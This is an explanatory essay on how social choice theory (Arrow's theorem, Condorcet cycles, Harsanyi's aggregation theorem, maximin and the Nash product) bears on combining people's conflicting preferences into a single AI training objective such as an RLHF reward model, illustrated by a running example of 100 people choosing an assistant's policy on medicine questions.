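# Combining conflicting human preferences into one AI objective: single and repeated decisions

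## What is being decided, by whom and how often?

Social choice theory is the study of how people with different preferences can reach a decision as a group. Its founders, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, proposed competing ways of counting votes in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. Voting is its best-known subject, but the same mathematics applies whenever several people's preferences must be combined into one outcome.

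AI developers now face a problem of this kind. People disagree about how an AI system should behave, and a system trained on one objective can follow only one answer. Sometimes a group can avoid the problem by splitting up. Friends who cannot agree on a restaurant can go to two. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that people could likewise build several AI systems, one for each group. They add that a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and that several systems with different goals may come into conflict. Where people must share a system, they need a way to combine their preferences.

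### The basic vocabulary

An *alternative* is one of the m options among which the group chooses. In elections the alternatives are candidates, but for an AI system it is less obvious what they should be. They could be the responses the system could give to a question, the general policies it could follow, or the objectives on which a developer could train it. Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating every possible setting of a neural network's parameters as an alternative, but reject this as unmanageable because nobody could form preferences over all of them.

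A *ranking* lists the alternatives in one person's order of preference. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an alternative is for a person. Utilities contain more information than rankings. If someone values three alternatives at 1, 0.8 and 0, we can work out their ranking, but values of 1, 0.1 and 0 would give the same ranking.

A *profile* is the list of all n people's preferences, and an *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into one choice, one ranking or one lottery. By this definition, majority rule is an aggregation rule, and so is a dictatorship, in which the outcome always follows one fixed person's preference. Even tiny groups have a very large number of possible rules. Three people voting on two alternatives can produce eight profiles, and for each profile a rule may pick the first alternative, pick the second or declare a tie. That makes 3⁸, or 6,561,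 possible rules.

The choice of rule can decide the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three rules produce three different winners from the same 23 voters' rankings of three alternatives. Eight voters put X first, nine put Y first and six put Z first. If each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, Z, and transfers its six votes to those voters' second choices, so X beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the alternatives two at a time, drops the narrowest majority where the majorities contradict each other, and makes Y the winner. Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more alternatives meets a short list of reasonable-looking demands, so every rule has some defect.

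A *lottery* is a probability distribution over alternatives, such as a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. A group may choose a lottery instead of a single alternative and let chance decide. Lotteries also give utilities a concrete meaning. A person who values an alternative at 0.8, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, finds it exactly as good as a lottery with an 80% chance of the best alternative and a 20% chance of the worst.

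A *policy* is a rule that tells the AI system what to do, or with what probabilities, in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt (the text a user has typed, along with any earlier conversation), and the policy assigns a probability to each possible response. Chance is therefore already part of how these systems work, and the same question asked twice may get different answers.

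### What an AI objective is, and who sets it

An AI *objective* is the standard used in training to judge which of a system's behaviours are better. In practice it is a formula or a learned score that training pushes the system to maximise. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the objective among several points in development where people outside the company have a legitimate interest, along with the choice of training data and whether to build the system at all. An objective can fix trade-offs between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost. According to the paper, a small number of decision-makers currently settle most such questions centrally.

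The most common way to bring other people's preferences into the objective is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A developer starts with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. People see two of its responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each response one score, so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

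Standard RLHF assumes that a single true score lies behind the comparisons and that people who disagree with it have made errors. This is sensible for some questions. If 100 people judge which of two summaries contains a factual mistake, a minority may have overlooked it. But people can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose that 51 of 100 people prefer a frank answer and 49 prefer a cautious one, and that all of them understand both answers. The reward model still needs one score for each answer, and whichever answer scores higher, some people's preference is overridden. Fitting the model therefore settles their disagreement by some aggregation rule, even if nobody chose one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes reward modelling under such disagreement as preference aggregation, and under idealised conditions the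 rule is close to one that Borda proposed.

The final training step can amplify a narrow majority. Such a majority may produce only a small difference between two scores, but Halpern and colleagues note that if the developer trains the system hard on those scores, this difference can shift a large amount of probability towards the winning response. An almost evenly split group can therefore end up with a system that nearly always gives the same side's answer.

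The decision also affects people who took no part in it. Conitzer and colleagues use the word *stakeholders* for everyone a system affects, and they observe that developers have typically used crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk to recruit the people who compare responses. The reward model has to extend those people's judgements to prompts and responses that none of them saw, and to users whom nobody asked. The method called constitutional AI replaces the comparisons with a written list of principles, but somebody must still decide whose principles go on the list and what happens when two of them conflict.

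### One choice, one objective, or many choices

How much a group can offer its losing members depends on what follows from the choice, and three situations need separate treatment.

The simplest case is a *one-shot decision*, in which a group makes one choice with one consequence and has no later choice that could even out gains and losses. A decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, comes close to this because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

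The problem is different when the group chooses an objective once and that objective then governs many acts. This is usually the case for a language model, which answers many prompts under one policy. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study a general version of the problem in *Policy Aggregation*. Several people share an environment in which each act affects what happens next. Each person has a different reward function, and so a different ideal policy, and the task is to find one policy for all of them. Although the group decides only once, the policy can favour different people in different acts.

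Finally, a group may decide repeatedly. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, model this as a series of rounds in which the voters stay the same but the alternatives may change. A voter's utility is the number of rounds in which the group picks something the voter approves of. Their examples include a university department that hires every year and a coalition government that must agree on a long programme. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) gives a simpler example of eight friends who go out for dinner every weekend, five of whom always want pizza and three of whom always want curry.

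If the friends hold a fresh majority vote each weekend, they eat pizza every time, so repetition alone does not help the three curry lovers. Chandak and colleagues likewise observe that under majority voting, a fixed bloc of 51% of voters gets its way in 100% of the decisions. But repetition makes it possible to use a rule that takes earlier rounds into account, so that groups can take turns.

Whether a real decision counts as one-shot depends more on its circumstances than on how often such decisions are made. The clearest case is an irreversible decision, which no later vote can undo. A decision may also be one-shot if it is reversible in principle but nobody can compensate the losers, either with money or by giving them their way on something else. Or the people involved may never decide anything together again, so a promise to return the favour is worth nothing. Choosing an AI objective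 can be a one-shot or a repeated decision. Even if developers regularly replace their models, the choice is one-shot when each new model starts from a new vote among different people, because those who lost the first vote gain nothing from the second.

The size of the stakes also matters. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) remark that few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. Flipping coins for the couple's many everyday decisions would be better, they argue, because each flip matters less and the advantages even out over time. In *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) therefore recommend voting methods that use chance for frequent decisions that are not momentous, but not for large, rare elections.

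### A running example

*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) illustrates the conflict with a group of ten people in which six favour A, four favour B, and all ten consider a third option, C, almost as good as their favourite. Jobst Heitzig later restated the example with utilities in a post to a mailing list on election methods. The difficulty is clearer in a larger and more evenly split group.

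Suppose 100 people share one AI assistant and must decide how it handles questions about medicines. Under policy A, the assistant answers in full, including doses. Under policy B, it refers every such question to a pharmacist. Under policy C, it gives general information and refers only questions about doses. Fifty-one people value A at 1, C at c and B at 0. The other 49 value B at 1, C at c and A at 0. Let c be 0.8.

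| Alternative | Utility for each of the 51 | Utility for each of the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |

Majority vote picks A. It beats B by 51 votes to 49, and it beats C by the same margin because all 51 people in the larger group prefer A to the compromise. The other 49 people get nothing, although C would have given everyone 0.8. The outcome does not depend on c, because the rankings would be the same even if C were worth 0.99 to everyone.

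Careful wording of the ballot would not make C win either, as long as the 51 vote together. Heitzig and colleagues call a voting method *majoritarian* if any group of more than half the voters can guarantee that the option it wants wins, and most familiar methods are majoritarian.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a majority vote between two options produces the largest total utility if everyone has equally much at stake. Between A and C, the stakes are very unequal. Moving from A to C lowers the utility of each of the 51 people by 0.2, a total loss of 10.2, and raises the utility of each of the 49 people by 0.8, a total gain of 39.2. C has the largest total of the three alternatives whenever c is above 0.51. These sums treat one person's 0.8 as equal to another's, which many economists, including Arrow, have refused to do.

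Another option is a fair coin toss between A and B. This would treat the two groups alike, giving each of the 100 people an expected utility of 0.5, but everyone would be better off with C.

It is less clear what the group ought to do. The 51 people can point out that everybody had one vote, that A beat each rival, and that choosing C would mean giving something up because of other people's claims about how much they care. The 49 can answer that they would lose everything so that the others could gain a little, and that they will have no second chance if the choice is made only once. A fair choice may not be a good one, and the table doesn't show which the group should want.

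## Why can no voting rule meet every reasonable demand?

In the running example, the majorities are consistent with one another and rank the policies A, C, B. With other preferences, majority voting may produce no ranking.

### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose three people must decide which quality a developer should work on first when training an assistant: accuracy, speed or warmth.

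| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | Speed | Warmth |
| 2 | Speed | Warmth | Accuracy |
| 3 | Warmth | Accuracy | Speed |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer accuracy to speed, and persons 1 and 2 prefer speed to warmth. A consistent individual with these two preferences would also prefer accuracy to warmth, but persons 2 and 3 prefer warmth to accuracy. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and social choice theorists call it a *Condorcet cycle*. It leaves the group without a *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote.

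A cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the result, because the quality left out of the first vote always wins the second. If the three people first choose between accuracy and speed, accuracy wins and then loses to warmth. If they start with speed and warmth, speed wins and then loses to accuracy.

The majority preferences of the 23 voters in the earlier example from Conitzer and colleagues also form a cycle: X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. How common cycles are depends on how similar people's preferences are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles should be probable in large electorates if every possible combination of voters' rankings is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

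A reward model cannot reproduce a cycle, because it gives each response a number and numbers have an order. Any scores it gives to three responses in a cycle will contradict at least one of the three majorities.

### Arrow's five conditions

With two alternatives there is no such difficulty. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that works for every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds positively to changes in votes. Arrow asked whether any rule could do as well with three or more. He wanted a rule that turns people's rankings into one ranking for the group, and he imposed five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out in their modern form. In plain words they are:

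- *All profiles allowed.* The rule must work whatever people prefer. If three people rank three alternatives and may declare ties, there are 13 possible rankings for each person and 2,197 possible profiles.
- *A complete and transitive result.* The group's ranking must compare every pair of alternatives, if only by declaring a tie. If it places x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it must place x at least as high as z.
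- *Unanimity.* If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group's ranking must place x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of x against y may depend only on how people rank x against y. Their opinions of z must make no difference.
- *No dictator.* There must be nobody whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem states that with three or more alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets four of them but can produce a cycle, which violates the condition that the ranking be transitive. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) presents the theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's discovery. For any rule without a dictator, a simple procedure finds a profile on which the remaining conditions contradict each other.

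### Why the conditions conflict

A standard proof starts with a rule that meets the first four conditions. A group is *decisive* if, for every pair of alternatives x and y, the rule places x above y whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By unanimity, the group of all n people is decisive. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups must also be decisive, down to a single person.

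The argument begins with a group G that wins on one pair, meaning that the rule places x above y when everyone in G prefers x and everyone outside G prefers y. Suppose the members of G rank x above y and y above z, while the outsiders rank y above both x and z. The rule places x above y because G wins on that pair, and y above z because everyone prefers y to z. By transitivity, it places x above z. The outsiders may rank x and z either way, and by independence the rule's ranking of x and z depends only on how people rank those two. The rule therefore places x above z whenever everyone in G does. Repeating the argument with the alternatives in different roles extends G's power to all pairs, so G is decisive.

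Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, G1 and G2. Suppose people have the preferences of a Condorcet cycle:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | x | y | z |
| G2 | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

All members of the decisive group prefer y to z, so the rule places y above z. It must also compare x with z. If it places x above z, it follows G1 against everyone else, so G1 is decisive. Otherwise, z is at least as high as x, and since y is above z, transitivity puts y above x. Only G2 prefers y to x, so G2 is decisive.

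Either way, one part of the group is decisive on its own. We can keep splitting the decisive part until it has one member. With 100 people, this takes at most seven splits if each is as close to half as possible. The remaining person is a dictator, so any rule that meets the first four conditions breaks the fifth.

### What each way out costs

The proof needs a profile that forms a cycle. If such profiles cannot occur, majority voting may meet all the other conditions. The best-known case is a *single-peaked* profile, in which the alternatives lie on a line and each person likes them less the further they lie to either side of their favourite. Tax rates are a plausible example. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting on such a profile always produces a ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. An even number can cause ties, but adding an imaginary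 voter with fixed preferences avoids them.

The running example is single-peaked if we order the policies by how much the assistant tells people, which gives A, C, B. A is the favourite of 51 of the 100 people, so it is also the median favourite. The median voter's favourite can therefore be at one end of the line even when a compromise lies in the middle.

This way out also works only if people's preferences happen to be single-peaked. No ordering of the alternatives makes the profile of a Condorcet cycle single-peaked (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). Accuracy, speed and warmth have no natural order, and people choosing between whole AI policies will often care about several such qualities. Discussion might help by getting people to see a question along one dimension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments comparing people's preferences before and after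 group deliberation are consistent with this idea, but more research is needed.

A rule can instead *drop independence*. Most familiar voting methods with three or more alternatives do this, including plurality, under which the alternative with the most first places wins. Plurality can give a poor result. If 34% of voters rank x, y, z, 33% rank y, z, x, and 33% rank z, y, x, then x wins although 66% of voters put it last. Borda's method, the points system that made Z win among the 23 voters, uses more of each ranking but also drops independence. In the running example it gives A 102 points, C 100 and B 98. If three of the 49 people change their ranking from B, C, A to C, B, A, then C rises to 103 points and beats A, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against C.

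Whether this is a defect is debatable. C has become the favourite of three people, which seems relevant to whether the group should choose it. Similarly, the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were relevant to comparing Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election, because Nader was on the ballot. However, the three people might still prefer B to C and have misreported their ranking to stop A from winning. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying he had designed his method for honest people. Without independence, whoever chooses the alternatives can also influence the result, and in RLHF the developer usually chooses which responses people compare.

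A group that needs only one policy could *ask for a winner instead of a ranking*, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that choose a single winner, or even a set of acceptable alternatives. A related proposal keeps the ranking but no longer requires ties to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that the other conditions then lead to an *oligarchy*, a set of people who get their way when they all agree, and any one of whom can veto a strict preference of the whole group. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, the rule is democratic but hardly ever decides anything. In the running example, people disagree about every pair of policies, so A, B and C would all tie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns the temptation to vote dishonestly, also applies to rules that always pick one winner.

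*Lotteries* can treat people more equally. We could draw one person at random and adopt that person's ranking for the group. The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, and it respects unanimity. The probability that x ends up above y is the share of people who prefer x to y, so opinions of z have no effect on it. Nobody is a dictator before the draw, and everyone has the same chance of being drawn. But the group must then accept one person's ranking, and in the running example C would never come first. A maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average in majority comparisons, would give accuracy, speed and warmth a one-third chance each. This treats the three people alike, but whichever quality is drawn, two of them would prefer the same other quality. Conitzer and colleagues see a possible advantage for language models, since varying the answer to a controversial question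 might be fairer than always leaving out the same side's considerations.

The remaining way out is to *collect more than rankings*. Voters could grade each alternative, and the group could rank the alternatives by their median grades. With a shared scale of grades, this method meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left grading out. But grades need to mean the same thing to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one voter's "good" is another's "excellent", grades may contain no more usable information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Median grading also wouldn't help the minority in the running example. If people grade their favourite policy excellent, C good and the remaining policy terrible, the median grade is excellent for A, good for C and terrible for B.

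Voters could also report utilities, but Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still applies if each person's utilities are on a separate scale. To avoid the theorem, a rule also needs a way to compare different people's utilities. Somebody has to justify those comparisons, but if we can make them, C wins in the running example both on total utility and under a rule that picks the best option for the worst-off person.

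### What the theorem means for AI

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies these results to RLHF. He infers from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. In his example, groups of 30%, 45% and 25% have the preferences of a Condorcet cycle. The 45% group's favourite wins if only first choices count, but if the 25% group's votes pass to its second choice, the 30% group's favourite wins with 55%. Two companies using different rules could therefore train different systems from the same preferences. Mishra recommends that developers state their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model.

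His stronger conclusion, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, relies on Sen's theorem about individual rights. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, deciding who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would rather have Prude read it than read it himself, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If Lewd may decide about his own reading, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". If Prude may decide about his, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that every rule that always respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of alternatives each produces such cycles for some sets of individual preferences.

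Mishra concludes that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and suggests building systems for particular groups and tasks instead. This goes further than Sen's theorem, which guarantees that some profile of preferences causes a conflict, but not that every user will experience one. Mishra's example also doesn't contain the conflict. One person ranks three statements about a political party in the order 3, 1, 2, and another ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. That gives the consistent order 2, 3, 1, which also respects the only preference the two people share, for 3 over 1.

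Sen's example produces a conflict because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. If users care only about their own conversations with an AI system, it can follow each user's wishes in that user's conversations without overriding a unanimous preference. The conflict returns when people also want to control what the system tells others, as they may with political or medical questions.

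Conitzer and colleagues draw a more constructive lesson from Arrow. They write that a rule for combining rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes, and that many rules do so. Social choice theorists have studied the strengths and weaknesses of these rules, and developers can use that work to choose among them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also treats social choice theory as a guide to decisions about AI. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that classical results usually concern the worst case and ignore how often different preferences occur in real data, so they can rule out methods that would work well in practice. An and Du propose using conditions like Arrow's to specify what a learned system should do and to test whether it complies, but they warn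 that a system may satisfy a condition in training and violate it when the data change.

Arrow's theorem supports this second reading better than it supports a general claim that alignment is impossible. It shows that a developer who combines rankings must give up at least one condition, but some conditions matter more than others and some conflicts may rarely occur. Mishra's proposal that developers disclose their voting rule is still sensible, because people can object to giving up a condition only if they know which one the developer gave up.

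## Can different people's utilities be added up?

In the running example, C wins if the group adds up everyone's utilities and picks the alternative with the largest total. Utilitarian philosophers have recommended this since Jeremy Bentham, but they rarely explained why a group should add the numbers rather than combine them in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took addition for granted, and that the economist John Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it.

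### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi published his theorem in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Followers of the economist Vilfredo Pareto had by then discredited the idea that we can measure people's utilities by intuition and add them. Abram Bergson had proposed that people should instead choose whatever formula for social welfare fits their own values. Harsanyi showed that three assumptions exclude every formula except a weighted sum:

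- *Rational individuals.* Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. The preferences are complete and transitive, they do not jump when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which of them is better.
- *A rational group.* The group's preferences over lotteries obey the same axioms.
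- *Pareto.* If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If, in addition, someone strictly prefers it, so does the group.

Anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. According to the theorem, the group's utility for an alternative x is then, apart from a constant that affects no choice,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

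where the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive numbers that do not depend on x.

The proof uses cases in which everyone is indifferent. Let c be 0.8 and add a policy D that everyone values at 0.2. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each of the 100 people an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a fair coin toss between C and D. Since everyone is indifferent between the two tosses, the group must be too, so U(A) + U(B) = U(C) + U(D). The sum of utilities satisfies this equation, because 51 + 49 = 80 + 20. If the group instead valued each policy by the utility of its worst-off member, the left side would be 0 and the right side 1. The group would then prefer the toss between C and D, although none of its members does.

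According to Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but several later authors proved the theorem correctly. Peitler and Schlag's version starts with a table of utilities, with a row for each person and a column for each alternative. Some columns may be combinations of others, as D's column is A's plus B's minus C's. For each of these, they construct two lotteries between which everyone is indifferent, so the group's utility for that alternative follows from its utilities for the others. The remaining columns are independent, so whatever utilities the group gives those alternatives, some set of weights on people's utilities reproduces them. The same weights must then fit the whole table, and the strict part of the Pareto condition lets us choose positive weights.

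The theorem does not determine the weights. With c at 0.8, C has the largest weighted sum if each of the 49 people has between about 0.26 and 4.16 times the weight of each of the 51. A has the largest sum below that range and B above it, so all three policies are compatible with Harsanyi's assumptions.

The unit of a person's utility function is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. Doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight changes none of the group's choices. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem could not establish equal weights without first giving a meaning to the scale of each person's utilities.

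In a separate argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing for a society without knowing which member they would be, with an equal chance of being each one. In the running example, this person would expect a utility of 0.51 from A, 0.49 from B and 0.8 from C. The philosopher John Rawls later argued that people in such a position should protect themselves against the worst outcome instead. Either way, the person must already be able to compare being one of the 51 under A with being one of the 49 under B, so the argument depends on a common scale that it cannot supply.

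The forum essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want on reflection. It argues that if our intuitions call for an extra term for equality in the AI's objective, we should give up those intuitions before the axioms. But the theorem requires people to agree about probabilities, which is a demanding condition for an objective that will govern many acts.

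### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, but the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from people's preferences over lotteries and may not be proportional to welfare.

Suppose C puts everyone's welfare 36% of the way from the level under their worst policy to the level under their best. Cautious people might still find C as good as a 60% chance of their favourite policy. Their utility for C is then 0.6, the square root of 0.36, and C's total utility is 60, against 51 for A. C's total welfare is only 36, so a utilitarian who cares about welfare would choose A. In this case, the total in Harsanyi's theorem is a sum of square roots of welfare. That is a *prioritarian* formula, which gives more importance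 to a gain when it goes to someone who has less.

Sen wrote that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers help to predict choices under uncertainty, but that nobody has to use them when talking about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen was prepared to maximise a weighted sum of these numbers and only wanted to disguise this with different terminology. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had a good reason to. Before decision theory, she argues, words such as "well-being" were not precise enough to settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to make the word precise, then showed that utilitarianism, in that sense, follows from his axioms. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that he established only a *weighted* sum.

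Utility can also be defined based on how strongly people prefer one change to another, as Franz Alt did. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) discusses a parallel theorem in which the group's preferences follow a weighted sum of utilities defined this way. So even if Greaves is right that the dispute is about the meaning of a word, someone designing an AI objective still has to choose a measure. In the example of the cautious people, that choice determines whether A or C is selected.

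### Putting people on one scale

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of comparison between people. Comparisons of *levels* are about whether one person is better off than another, while comparisons of *units* are about how one person's gain compares with another's loss. Adding utilities requires only comparisons of units. For example, if we add 1 to every utility of the 49 people, each policy's total rises by 49 and the order of the policies stays the same.

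Multiplying is different, and it matters most when the compromise is poor. Let c be 0.4. The totals are then 51 for A, 49 for B and 40 for C, so A wins. If we double the utilities of the 49, B wins easily:

| Utilities of the 49 | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 51 | 49 | 40 |
| Doubled | 51 | 98 | 59.6 |

An increase of just over 4% would be enough. Nobody's ranking or choice between any two lotteries has changed, so we could not determine which row is correct by observing what people choose for themselves.

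The usual solution is to *normalise* by setting everyone's worst alternative at 0 and their best at 1, which undoes any doubling. Economists call adding up the normalised utilities *relative utilitarianism*, and the running example already uses this scale. But normalising is itself a decision about how much people count. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it treats a person who is content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, once each has their favourite.

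The result also depends on which alternatives we use to find each person's best and worst. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce, in which four of five children get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure and x would not. If we normalise over x and y alone, the extra toy counts as much as the fifth child's life, and x has the higher total, 4 to 1. If we also include imaginable alternatives in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing on their scales, and y has the higher total.

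Peitler and Schlag derive two rules from axioms close to Arrow's. One rule normalises utilities over the *menu*, which is the set of available alternatives. The other normalises them over every alternative possible in the setting. They recommend the menu for bargaining, where people should ignore outcomes that nobody would accept, and the whole setting for public policy. They also warn that a planner who may adjust the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

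The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose c is still 0.4 and a developer adds a policy E, under which the assistant refuses all health questions. The 51 think E is as far below B as B is below A, while the 49 dislike E as much as A. Normalising over the new menu gives each of the 51 a utility of 1 for A, 0.7 for C, 0.5 for B and 0 for E, and leaves the 49's utilities for A, B and C unchanged. The totals are now 51 for A, 74.5 for B, 55.3 for C and 0 for E, so adding a policy that nobody wants has made B the winner.

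Money is another possible common scale, but it can rank policies differently from normalised utility. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government makes the firm charge everyone the same, the price becomes $30. The consumers' combined benefit in dollars rises from $71,250 to $82,500. The adults' normalised utility rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, while the students' falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. If the groups are equally large, the single price therefore lowers total normalised utility even though it raises the total benefit in dollars. The adults could compensate the students and still be better off, but governments rarely arrange such payments.

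### Maximin and the Nash product

*Maximin* judges an alternative by the utility of the person who is worst off under it. *Leximin* breaks ties in maximin by the utility of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Both rules require comparing people's utility levels but not their units. With c at 0.4, A and B each leave somebody at 0, so C is best under maximin. If the group may use lotteries and judges them by expected utility, a fair coin toss between A and B is better still, because it gives everyone 0.5.

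Under maximin, doubling the scale of the 49's utilities hurts them. They now appear better off, so the rule gives A a probability of two-thirds and B only one-third. Changing the level of their utilities can also change the result. If we exclude lotteries and add 1 to every utility of the 49 on the original scale, the choice changes from C to A.

If we can compare both levels and units of utility between people, there is a strong case for using either addition or leximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers about rules that meet versions of Arrow's conditions, treat everyone alike, don't always give the best-off person their way, and aren't affected by people who are indifferent between all alternatives. Every such rule is either leximin or agrees with the utilitarian sum except possibly when totals are tied.

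The *Nash product* does not need interpersonal comparisons at all. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 for bargaining problems. It starts from a *fallback*, the outcome if people fail to agree, and multiplies everyone's gains over it:

(v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂) × … × (vₙ − dₙ).

Here vᵢ is person i's expected utility from a lottery, and dᵢ is their utility from the fallback. The group picks the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's gains, vᵢ − dᵢ, among those that leave nobody below their fallback.

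Suppose that without an agreement the assistant is switched off, which everyone values at 0. With c at 0.4, a lottery that picks A with probability p and B otherwise has a Nash product of p⁵¹ × (1 − p)⁴⁹. This is largest when p is 0.51, so the group picks A with a probability of 51% and B with a probability of 49%. Giving C some probability would lower the product, because C is worth only 0.4 to everyone, while a coin toss between A and B is worth 0.5. Doubling the scale of the 49 multiplies every lottery's product by 2⁴⁹, so the choice stays the same. When c is at least 0.51, for example 0.8, the group picks C for certain.

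These results are attractive, but they depend on lotteries being available. Without lotteries, A and B each have a product of 0 because somebody gains nothing, so the rule would pick C even if C were worth only 0.01 to everyone.

The Nash product also violates one of Harsanyi's assumptions. With c at 0.4, it ranks a lottery over A and B above both A and B, although under the expected utility axioms a mixture of two outcomes can never be better than both. Peitler and Schlag regard this as a reason to reject the Nash product. But others, starting with Peter Diamond in 1967, have questioned whether a group should obey these axioms. A group may have a reason to toss a coin between two outcomes if that gives both sides a chance, even though a single person who likes the outcomes equally would gain nothing from the toss. Anyone who finds that reason convincing has to reject Harsanyi's second assumption,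 and therefore his argument for adding utilities.

### How the fallback affects a bargain

The Nash product replaces the problem of comparing people with the problem of choosing a fallback. A second well-known method, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, has the same difficulty. It applies to two parties and gives each the same share of the largest gain it could hope for. If we treat the 51 and the 49 as two parties for this method, and keep c at 0.4, the results are:

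| What happens without agreement | Value to the 51 | Value to the 49 | Nash product | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is switched off | 0 | 0 | 51% A, 49% B | 50% A, 50% B |
| 30% chance of A, otherwise switched off | 0.3 | 0 | 65.7% A, 34.3% B | 65% A, 35% B |
| B stays in force | 0 | 1 | B | B |

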